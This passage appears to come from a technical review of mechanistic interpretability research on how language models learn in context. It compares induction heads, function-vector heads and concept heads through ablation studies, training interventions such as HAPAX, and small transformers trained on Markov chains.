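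In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. This difference grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds of head had similar effects. The results also held when the heads' outputs were set to zero or replaced with another head's output. Most of the apparent effect of removing induction heads in the first experiment therefore came from a few heads that scored high as both induction and function-vector heads.

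However, the comparison favours function-vector heads, because their score measures how much they help the model answer few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and evaluation does not remove this advantage. The experiment also cannot show which function matters in a head that has both, but it does show that a high induction score alone is a poor guide to whether a larger model needs a head for few-shot tasks.

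The function-vector scores also don't explain why these heads matter more in larger models. The scores did not rise consistently with model size, and they were very low in Llama 2 7B. They were highest in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, whose heads have unusually many dimensions for models of that size.

### Why the studies disagree

The token-loss difference explains much of the disagreement with Olsson's team. Yin and Steinhardt measured it on 10,000 texts and found the opposite pattern. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads while sparing function-vector heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. This is unsurprising, since copying helps predict late tokens even in a document with no task to infer. In the smallest models, neither removal had much more effect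 than removing random heads.

Model size also separates the two studies, because Olsson's team ran its ablations only on small models, where induction heads matter relatively more.

Neither explanation applies to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models larger than any of the other study's twelve. But they did not spare function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, so the correlation between the two scores could explain their result. The tasks may also matter, because a model can learn what "Foo" and "Bar" mean only from the prompt and has to answer by copying one of them, as induction heads do. Repeating the experiment while sparing function-vector heads would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from losing induction.

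### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked heads across eight training checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or falling slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and grew stronger until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, then continued to rise gradually.

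Many heads that later became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn a more effective one. Alternatively, the heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling because they divide their attention between more purposes. Yin and Steinhardt consider this second explanation less likely because removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still substantially impairs in-context learning. But the first explanation doesn't account for the function-vector heads that had low induction scores throughout training. These observations also cannot show that function-vector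 heads need induction heads to form.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The usual induction score may also miss heads that copy meanings. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. They wrote prompts that repeated a sequence of random tokens followed by a multi-token word. One such word is "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They took each head's output from just before the second "waxwing" and inserted it into a prompt whose first half did not contain the word. If this raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, the head was probably carrying the whole word, and they called it a concept induction head. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the effect on the next token's probability.

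The two kinds of head attend to different tokens. Before a model copies "windowpane", token heads attend to "window", while concept heads attend to the last token, "ane". Earlier studies found that models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token.

To test what each kind of head does, the researchers gave models a list of ten words followed by the start of a parallel list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but had no effect on exact copying. Removing token heads made the model fail to copy nonsense tokens but left the other tasks intact. The model could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because it can copy them by meaning or token by token. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the effects of removing token heads were less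 clear in Pythia-6.9B.

Without 32 of its token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly. In one, it changed "my poet's fiery orb" to "his fiery orb" and rearranged the words around it. After the same removal, Llama-3-8B rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that does the same thing.

Feucht and colleagues then took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote "child" in Chinese. When they instead moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-English prompt to a German-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English. Concept heads therefore seem to carry the word's meaning, while function-vector heads determine the output language.

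The two groups overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score also had the highest function-vector score. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the function-vector heads from Llama 2 7B, they probably also removed its strongest concept head, so some of the damage could come from losing word meanings. They also computed their induction score on random tokens, so it selected heads that copy tokens and could have missed many concept heads. The small effect of removing induction heads may therefore hold only for heads that copy individual tokens.

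### Tracing a graph from a random walk

Researchers also disagree about whether induction heads explain how models learn a graph from a prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4-by-4 grid and took a random walk between neighbouring words. The prompt listed the words in the order of the walk without describing the grid. With enough context, the probability Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next word being a neighbour of the current one rose to about 0.9.

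The model's representations changed as well. The researchers averaged the residual stream for each word and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which they varied most. In later layers, the 16 points formed a grid. To measure this, the team used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of words i and j

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the two words are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly, so Park and colleagues argue that the reorganization is what allows the model to perform the task.

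They considered a simpler explanation, that the model copies neighbours it has already seen. If there are n words, they estimated the chance that a given word has appeared at least once in a context of length l as

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For 25 words and a context of 50, the chance that the word has appeared at least once is 87%, and the chance that it has appeared at least twice is 60%. The model's accuracy followed neither curve, rising slowly at first and then faster. But these curves assume that the model becomes fully accurate as soon as a word has appeared once or twice. If copying becomes more reliable with each repetition, accuracy could follow a different curve. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same task, treats its copying baseline only as a sign of when copying becomes possible.

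Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying does explain the results. In a random walk, any word that followed "apple" before must be its neighbour, so an induction circuit always suggests a valid next word. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the top 4 induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.60, and zeroing the top 32 lowered it to 0.40. Zeroing the top 32 previous-token heads lowered it to 0.30, while zeroing 32 random heads left it at about 0.85.

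The grid remained visible without the 32 induction heads, even though accuracy had fallen by more than half. It broke down without the previous-token heads. Arditi suggests that these heads create the grid by adding information about the preceding word, which is always a neighbour, to the vector for the current word. Averaging over many occurrences then mixes each word with all its neighbours:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (1/|N(i)|) Σ eⱼ, summed over the neighbours j in N(i)

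Here eᵢ is the word's original vector and N(i) is the set of its neighbours. Applying this step once to 16 random vectors produced a clear grid. If the model's grid arises the same way, it is a by-product of the induction circuit, and the model does not need it as a map. However, Arditi notes that previous-token heads are active from the start of the text, while the grid appears only much later, so mixing cannot be the whole explanation.

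Interventions on the principal components suggest that the grid itself matters. Park's team changed the current word's first two components to match those of another word. On a grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Jack Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed a three-dimensional subspace containing most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing a random subspace had no effect.

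Ransome then removed the subspace together with what he calls copy heads, which appear from the results to be Arditi's previous-token heads. Accuracy was 28% without the top 32 heads and 20% when he removed the subspace as well, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. He concludes that the grid is a significant part of how these heads contribute to accuracy, though not all of it.

This reconciles the two accounts only partly, because the same components also help the model distinguish the 16 words. Changing them may make the model treat "apple" as "sand", and an ordinary induction circuit would then predict the words that followed "sand". Removing them may make words harder to match. Both interventions show that the model uses information in these directions, but not that it uses the words' arrangement as a grid.

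Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B can use the grid for anything else. The models reliably continued a random walk placed at the start of their own response. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, although the grid was at least as clear in their representations. An induction circuit would explain the difference, because when the model starts its answer, the current token is no longer the last word of the walk, so the circuit has nothing useful to match.

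In a second test, the prompt gave the walk, then examples pairing each word with the word two steps below it on the grid. The models answered correctly about 40% of the time at best. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead of the walk, accuracy was typically much higher and exceeded 75% for some models, so learning the rule was not the models' only difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely inert, meaning the information is present but the model does not use it. This fits Arditi's account better than the idea that the model builds a map it can use for other purposes.

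### Heads that suppress the right answer

Removing a head can also improve accuracy. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models, focusing on heads that respond to the labels in few-shot examples. Each prompt had four labeled pairs of digits, such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B", followed by a new pair. A hidden rule determined the label. In the hierarchical tasks, the rule might be whether the digits add up to more than 7, and in the modular tasks, whether their sum is divisible by a certain number.

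Wang measured what each head contributes by comparing prompts that ended with the same pair of digits but demonstrated different rules. A head's score is the part of the resulting change that passes directly from the head to the output, divided by the whole change. Wang called heads that scored at least 0.05 "writers" because they support the right label, and heads that scored −0.05 or lower "cancellers" because they oppose it. The table shows accuracy on 500 new prompts after setting each group to zero.

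| Model and rules | Intact | Cancellers removed | Writers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, hierarchical | 54.6% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.6% |
| Pythia-1B, hierarchical | 57.6% | 60.0% | 41.6% | 45.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B, hierarchical | 60.8% | 65.4% | 53.6% | 60.4% |
| Pythia-410M, modular | 55.6% | 59.0% | 54.8% | 64.0% |
| Pythia-1B, modular | 54.6% | 58.2% | 31.2% | 38.6% |
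| Pythia-1.4B, modular | 56.2% | 59.8% | 55.6% | 50.4% |

Removing cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but these models were barely better than guessing. The accuracy results were also less consistent when Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages. Removing cancellers then changed accuracy by −0.2 to 7.4 points, and removing writers raised it on the modular tasks. The evidence for the two roles is stronger when performance is measured by how much more probable the right label was than the wrong one. By this measure, writers helped and cancellers hurt in all six cases with either method.

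A group of heads can appear unimportant when its members have substantial but opposite effects. In the first row of the table, removing the writers reduced the right label's advantage by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged.

Some heads changed roles between tasks. In Pythia-410M, the heads that acted as cancellers in the hierarchical task supported the right answer as a group when the task was to give antonyms, and removing them lowered that answer's logit by 1.56. They still opposed the right answer when the task was to name a country's capital. Head 4 in layer 11 was a canceller for both kinds of rule, but it slightly supported the right answer for antonyms and had almost no effect for capitals. A circuit comparison would count these heads as shared between the rule task and the antonym task, even though they hinder the rule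 task and help with antonyms.

Wang selected heads differently from Todd and colleagues, who ranked them by how much they restored the right answer. A canceller would tend to score poorly in that ranking, so the function-vector heads in other studies are probably mostly writers.

### Self-repair

A small drop in accuracy after an ablation can also be misleading because other parts of the model may compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. When they replaced the output of the attention heads in layer 18 on one prompt, the heads in layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Some later MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less.

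Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for individual heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else responded to the ablation, the logit would fall by that amount, so

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The researchers found self-repair in several families of models, mainly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

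Part of the compensation, possibly 30%, comes from a step that rescales the residual stream just before the output layer. This step divides the vector by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

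With an original logit of 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5 (invented numbers), the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss, without any other head or neuron compensating. Rushing and Nanda found that setting a head to zero can strengthen this rescaling effect enough to raise the logit of the right token, even if the head was supporting that token. Rescaling probably does not explain the accuracy gains that Wang found, because it is much more likely to change the size of the gap between two labels' logits than to change which label has the higher logit.

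Because of self-repair, Yin and Steinhardt's ablations could understate how much an intact model uses its induction heads. But self-repair could explain their main result only if it were much stronger for induction heads than for function-vector heads. The heads' effects could also offset each other. Olsson's team found that some heads with high prefix-matching scores lower the logit of the token they attend to, so a group chosen by attention alone could include both heads that raise that logit and heads that lower it. Removing the two kinds separately, as Wang did, would show whether the small overall effect of removing induction heads hides larger ones that cancel out.

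## Changing the training to suppress or encourage copying

Removing a head from a finished model shows whether the model still depends on it. As Barez and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether the head's formation caused an ability to develop. If induction helps a model learn a more effective mechanism, as Yin and Steinhardt suggest, removing induction heads at the end of training might do little harm even though the model once needed them. A finished model might also depend on heads that it would never have needed if training had led it to a different solution.

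The heads that perform a given function also change during training. Some induction heads turn into function-vector heads, as the previous section described. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) studied three models, each with about 1 billion active parameters, and found that the first induction heads to appear overlapped by only about a third with those at the end of training. Some of the early heads became attention sinks and stopped contributing to copying.

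In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining why a behaviour developed requires studying the training process and intervening in it. For copying, researchers can train two models that differ only in that copying is less useful for prediction during one model's training. If that model still learns abstractive tasks, strong copying was not a necessary step. Olsson's team made an early intervention of this kind by adding smeared keys to their models. But this made induction easier instead of harder, and the team judged the result by the token-loss difference, not by few-shot accuracy.

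### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model without rewarding it for predictions that an induction head could make. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but some tokens don't count towards the loss. Position j is masked in this way if the same pair of tokens occurred earlier in the text:

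(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some i < j

Training then uses the average loss over the remaining positions.

Suppose again that each word and full stop is one token, this time in the text "Anna Lopez wrote the letter. Anna Lopez posted the letter." In the second sentence, the rule masks "Lopez" because "Anna Lopez" has already occurred. It also masks "letter" and the final full stop. "Anna" still counts because no earlier "Anna" followed a full stop, and "the" counts because it follows "posted" instead of "wrote".

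The word "posted" also counts toward the loss, and here an induction head would promote "wrote", which followed "Lopez" the first time. At every position that counts, the correct token has never followed the current token earlier in the text, so simple induction always gives a wrong answer. HAPAX therefore both removes the reward for copying and penalizes it.

Şahin and colleagues settled on this method after more direct ones failed. Copying still reduced the loss, so the model kept learning to do it. When they penalized the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3, a model with 160 million parameters ended up with about three times as many high-scoring heads as usual.

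### How much copying remained

The main experiment compared two 1-billion-parameter models, one trained normally and one with HAPAX. Both trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but HAPAX masked 31.7% of them. The copying test used sequences of 25 random tokens that began to repeat. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on this test was 66% lower, in relative terms, than the ordinary model's.

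To check whether HAPAX copied badly only because it learned from fewer tokens, the researchers trained a third model with the same number of masked positions in each text, chosen at random. After 5,000 of the 19,900 training steps, the ordinary model copied correctly 93.7% of the time and the randomly masked model 93.5%, compared with 13.3% for HAPAX. The choice of masked positions therefore caused the drop. The randomly masked model's training stopped there, so this control covers the period in which copying normally appears but not the rest of training.

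The HAPAX model also did worse on extractive tasks. Its accuracy at choosing the first of three listed items, as in the "lemon" task in the first section, was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly. Only one head in the HAPAX model did, and its score rose gradually. Six of the ten highest-scoring HAPAX heads made the token they attended to less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

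Some prefix matching may survive because its first step, which carries information about the preceding token, has other uses, such as helping a model combine the pieces of a word. Later heads can use this information even if training doesn't reward them for copying. When the researchers inserted the output of a layer with previous-token heads into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score among its later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads in the fully trained ordinary model. The random starting weights therefore seem to give some heads a slight tendency towards prefix matching.

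### Abstractive tasks without strong copying

The researchers tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. In the standard version, the right answer sometimes appears among the examples, because tasks such as sentiment analysis have few possible answers. A second version excludes examples with that answer. The table shows average accuracy for each version.

| Tasks | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
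|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying and answering questions (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Suppressing copying had little effect on average accuracy in the standard version. When the answer was excluded from the examples, the HAPAX model did better than the ordinary model on 26 of the 28 tasks where they differed significantly. Şahin and colleagues conclude that some of the ordinary model's success on the standard version comes from copying answers from the examples.

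The second version, which excludes the correct answer from the examples, probably overstates HAPAX's advantage. In a few-shot prompt, the same separator comes before every answer, so an induction head at the last separator promotes the earlier answers. HAPAX trains the model not to repeat what followed earlier occurrences of a token, which helps when every earlier answer is wrong for the new input and hurts when one is right. On sentiment analysis, the ordinary model scored 64.6% and HAPAX 17.4% in the standard version. In the second version, all five examples carry the same label, which is wrong for the new input, and the ordinary model scored 2.7% and HAPAX 36.8%.

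Tasks whose answers rarely repeat give a fairer comparison. Excluding the answer made almost no difference on tasks about word forms and meanings, and HAPAX did better than the ordinary model on these tasks either way. For example, it put verbs into the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model. But the ordinary model was better at capitalizing whole words (78.2% against 59.0%), where the answer is nearly a copy of the input.

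Both models began to improve on abstractive tasks at similar points in training, so weaker copying did not delay this improvement. The models also did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, which suggests that they were learning from the prompt as well as recalling facts.

### Function-vector heads and text that cannot be copied

Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model. Removing them reduced accuracy on abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did, as Yin and Steinhardt had found in ordinary models. Concept heads, which copy whole words by meaning, also formed and had scores similar to those in the ordinary model. Very few HAPAX heads ever had high induction scores, so a model can develop function-vector heads without first developing many strong induction heads, even if some function-vector heads begin as induction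 heads in ordinary training.

Previous-token heads may matter more than the heads that copy. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads from the ordinary model reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Such removals affected the HAPAX model less, which the researchers attribute to more distributed strategies for in-context learning.

In the HAPAX model, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens worsened over training, whereas in the ordinary model it rose suddenly, as Olsson's team had found. A researcher relying on this measure would conclude that the HAPAX model had failed to learn from context, although its few-shot accuracy shows that it did learn.

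The researchers then calculated the difference only for texts in which induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model no longer showed the sudden rise, and the two models no longer differed significantly on this measure. The HAPAX model had a lower loss than the ordinary model at both positions. The original rise therefore mainly reflects copying, which helps predict nearly a third of the tokens in the training data.

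### How far the HAPAX result extends

HAPAX weakens induction but doesn't eliminate it. The HAPAX model still copied random sequences about a third as accurately as the ordinary model, so a small amount of induction might be enough to help other abilities develop.

A stricter version of the method partly tested this. It also masked tokens when a similar pair had appeared earlier, such as the same word with and without a space in front. This masked 52.5% of tokens, and accuracy on random sequences was 89% lower than in the ordinary model. Abstractive accuracy also fell below the ordinary model's, to 10.9% in the standard version and 12.8% with the answer excluded. This could mean the remaining induction had been useful. But the stricter rule also removed much of the training signal that had nothing to do with copying, and the researchers did not train a comparison model with the same share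 of tokens masked at random. The results also varied between tasks. Accuracy on capital cities was nearly the same as the ordinary model's (29.1% against 29.6%), and translation improved.

Absolute accuracy was low in every model, especially on translation, so the experiment provides little evidence about abilities that appear only in stronger models. Larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters and trained on 52.4 billion tokens, gave a similar result. HAPAX scored 25.2% against the ordinary model's 23.0% in the standard version, and 30.3% against 18.4% with the answer excluded.

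The main comparison uses a single random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Two supplementary pairs of runs used other seeds, hardware and numerical precision, and showed the same pattern. With the answer excluded, both kinds of model stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved together, well after the ordinary models' token-loss difference had peaked at about step 1,600. Abstractive ability therefore appeared after strong copying in ordinary training, but it followed the same schedule without strong copying.

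### Adding practice at copying

If a limited ability to copy were the main obstacle to learning from context, training a model to copy more should improve its few-shot performance. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this by adding artificial sequences to the training text. Each sequence contained 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. A second version of the training data repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixed both directions.

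The chance of inserting a sequence before a natural text was

m(t) = 0.5 × (1 − t/T)

where t is the number of natural tokens the model has read and T is the total planned for the run. The chance started at 50%, fell to 25% halfway through and reached zero at the end, so most of the practice came early. The researchers trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three seeds for each. At each size, every model had the same computing budget, so the artificial sequences replaced some natural text.

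At the two smaller model sizes, training with the extra sequences produced induction heads in earlier layers. At the largest size, however, the model trained only on natural text had earlier and stronger induction heads. Accuracy on standard few-shot benchmarks hardly changed at any size. On 19 of the simple tasks that Todd's team used, training only on natural text clearly gave the best results at 1 billion parameters. The extra sequences also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

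Sabry and Belz then tested whether the models depended on their induction heads. They removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, and at least one per layer, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the 19 tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Copying practice: induction heads removed | Copying practice: random heads removed |
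|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads did the most damage to models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz suggest that early practice creates several redundant induction heads, none of which is particularly necessary. They conclude that training can produce a mechanism without making the model depend on it.

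The second part of this conclusion rests on noisy measurements. Removing random heads raised the smallest model's accuracy by 17%, so effects of this size can occur even when the removed heads have no special role. At 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between the effects of removing induction heads and removing random heads was larger after copying practice (14.1 points) than after natural text alone (10.4 points). The ablation also did not exclude function-vector heads, and their removal may have caused some of the damage.

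The lack of improvement on few-shot tasks is the stronger finding, but sequences of random tokens may be poor training data. They contain no meaning, and the model might have learned more from the natural text they replaced. At 1 billion parameters, the extra sequences did not strengthen the induction heads, so the result at that size doesn't show what effect stronger heads would have had.

### Copying layers along with their heads

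Researchers can also change how much a model uses induction by changing how it acquires its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares three models, each of which applies 36 layers in its final form. A standard model trains 36 separate layers from the start. A grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates the middle four until it has 36. For example, when it grows from eight layers to twelve, the new stack consists of these old layers:

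0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7

The copies start with identical weights and then train independently. A looped model has 28 different layers and applies eight of them twice. All three models train on the same 100 billion tokens, and the standard model has about 3 billion parameters.

Duplicating a layer also duplicates its attention heads. The researchers took the 12 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the final grown model and traced them back through each duplication. All 12 came from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten came from two of those four, which already had high scores before the model first grew. The copies could have changed function during later training, but many remained strong induction heads, spaced at multiples of four layers, so the model reuses an early computation at several depths.

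The grown and looped models also depended more on induction heads than the standard model did. Following Yin and Steinhardt, the researchers removed heads with high prefix-matching scores but kept the top function-vector heads. When they removed enough heads, few-shot performance and the token-loss difference fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In all three models, however, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did.

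The grown model was also better at some few-shot tasks. Given eight examples, it was about 7 percentage points more accurate than the standard model on school-level mathematics problems. It finished training with higher prefix-matching scores but lower function-vector scores than the standard model. Better few-shot performance can therefore accompany greater use of induction. But the study doesn't show that the copied induction heads caused the improvement, because growth also duplicates everything else in a layer, including its MLP block, and the researchers trained only one language model of each type at each size.

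A smaller experiment suggests that starting with few layers may also matter. Transformers had to label images of handwritten characters using examples whose labels changed with every sequence, so memorizing the labels didn't help. The grown and looped models learned to use the examples sooner than a standard 12-layer model did, but so did a standard model with four layers.

### Whether other abilities depend on copying

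The HAPAX experiment is the most direct evidence on whether other in-context abilities depend on copying, because it weakens copying during training and measures what develops. Its result counts against the idea that a model must form many strong induction heads before it can learn abstractive tasks. Sabry and Belz's results suggest that practice at copying is not enough to improve these tasks, though their evidence is weaker because the added data did not reliably strengthen induction heads. The depth-growth study shows that induction can still contribute to few-shot performance, and that how much it contributes depends on how the model is built.

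Copying may develop early because ordinary text often repeats itself, and other in-context abilities may develop alongside it. These abilities could still share an earlier step with copying, since both seem to depend on previous-token heads. To test whether abstractive tasks need that step, researchers could prevent a model from passing on information about the preceding token throughout training. HAPAX leaves that information available and removes only the reward for using it to copy.

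## Training small transformers on artificial tasks

HAPAX changes how much a model gains from copying, but it uses natural text, for which nobody can write down the best possible prediction method. When researchers generate the training data themselves, they know the rule behind each sequence, so they can often derive the best algorithm for predicting it and compare that algorithm with what the network learned. The networks are also small enough to train many times under different conditions.

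An early example is *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Its prompts contain inputs x, each a list of 20 random numbers, and outputs y = w·x, where the weights w are new in every prompt. Least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors on the examples, has the lowest possible average error, so the gap between a network's error and that of least squares shows how much the network could still improve. Different algorithms can make similar predictions, however, so researchers also have to examine the network's internal activity to find out which one it uses.

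### The statistical induction head

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on chains with two or three states. Every sequence had new transition probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the context.

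In the context A B A C A B A, B has followed A twice and C has followed it once. Based on these frequencies, the next state is B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Two attention layers can compute these probabilities.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Preceding state, added by layer 1 | none | A | B | A | C | A | B |
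| Attention from position 7 in layer 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The first layer attends to the previous position and copies its state. In the second layer, the query for the final A matches the three positions that follow an earlier A. The softmax divides the attention equally between them, and the average of their values is two parts B to one part C. This is the ordinary induction circuit, but it estimates probabilities because it averages over all the matches. When all the matches hold the same state, the circuit copies that state. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) similarly describes soft matching as a smoothed estimate based on partial matches.

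The raw frequencies are not quite the best prediction. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the optimal estimate is

P(next state is j) = (c + 1)/(n + k)

where c is the number of times j has followed the current state, n is the number of transitions from that state so far, and k is the number of states. In the example, this gives 3/6 for B, 2/6 for C and 1/6 for A, which has not yet followed itself. The difference shrinks as the context gets longer.

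The trained networks came close to the optimal loss, and their attention patterns matched the two steps above. The networks learned this solution in stages. At first they gave every state the same probability, and then they gave each state a probability based on how often it had appeared. In the example, this second strategy gives A a probability of 4/7, even though A has never followed A. After a long plateau, the networks abruptly switched to using the transitions between states.

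The simpler strategy seems to delay learning of the better one. Networks learned faster from chains in which state frequencies carried no information, even when tested on the original chains. Edelman and colleagues leave open how far these findings extend to natural text.

### Few chains and many chains

A network trained repeatedly on the same Markov chains can memorize them instead. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers only on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state chains. The transformers could either estimate the transition probabilities from the context or identify which chain produced it and use stored probabilities. Identifying the chain takes less context, but it fails on chains outside the training set.

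The number of chains determined which mechanism the network used.

| Chains in training | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network memorizes the chains and identifies the current one |
| About 94 to 7,000 | A statistical induction head forms, but memorization replaces it if training continues long enough |
| More than about 7,000 | The statistical induction head remains |

The memorizing circuit also begins by attending to the previous state. The first MLP block then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence:

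φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The second MLP block combines φ, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, with the current state to predict the next state. When they replaced φ with the task vector from a different chain, the network made its prediction using that chain's probabilities.

This circuit needs the first MLP block because λ has to be nonlinear. If λ added a vector for each of the two states, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs. The sequences A A B B A A B B and A B A B A B A B would then have almost the same average, despite their different transitions.

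The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. The network takes longer to memorize more chains, but it forms the induction head in about the same time regardless of how many chains there are. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and telling the network which chain it was seeing raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold, which the researchers estimated by extrapolation, probably reflects how many chains the network can store and retrieve.

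A task vector can also support generalization. In a simplified model that could not form an induction head, the averaging circuit learned to predict new chains, given enough training chains and a large enough task vector. Good performance on unfamiliar sequences therefore does not prove that a network uses induction.

The two mechanisms resemble the induction heads and function vectors of language models. Gibson and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a circuit in a large language model that implements such latent task representations. The process that Bakalova's team traced in Gemma is broadly similar, since it combines information within examples and then collects it at the last token. However, the thresholds come from two-layer networks with 64-dimensional vectors, and the study did not test whether language models have similar thresholds.

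### Why induction heads form suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of an induction circuit have to develop together before it works. They trained two-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters with randomly chosen labels, followed by another character from one of the two classes. Throughout training, they clamped parts of the circuit by supplying the activity a finished part would produce, while the network learned the rest.

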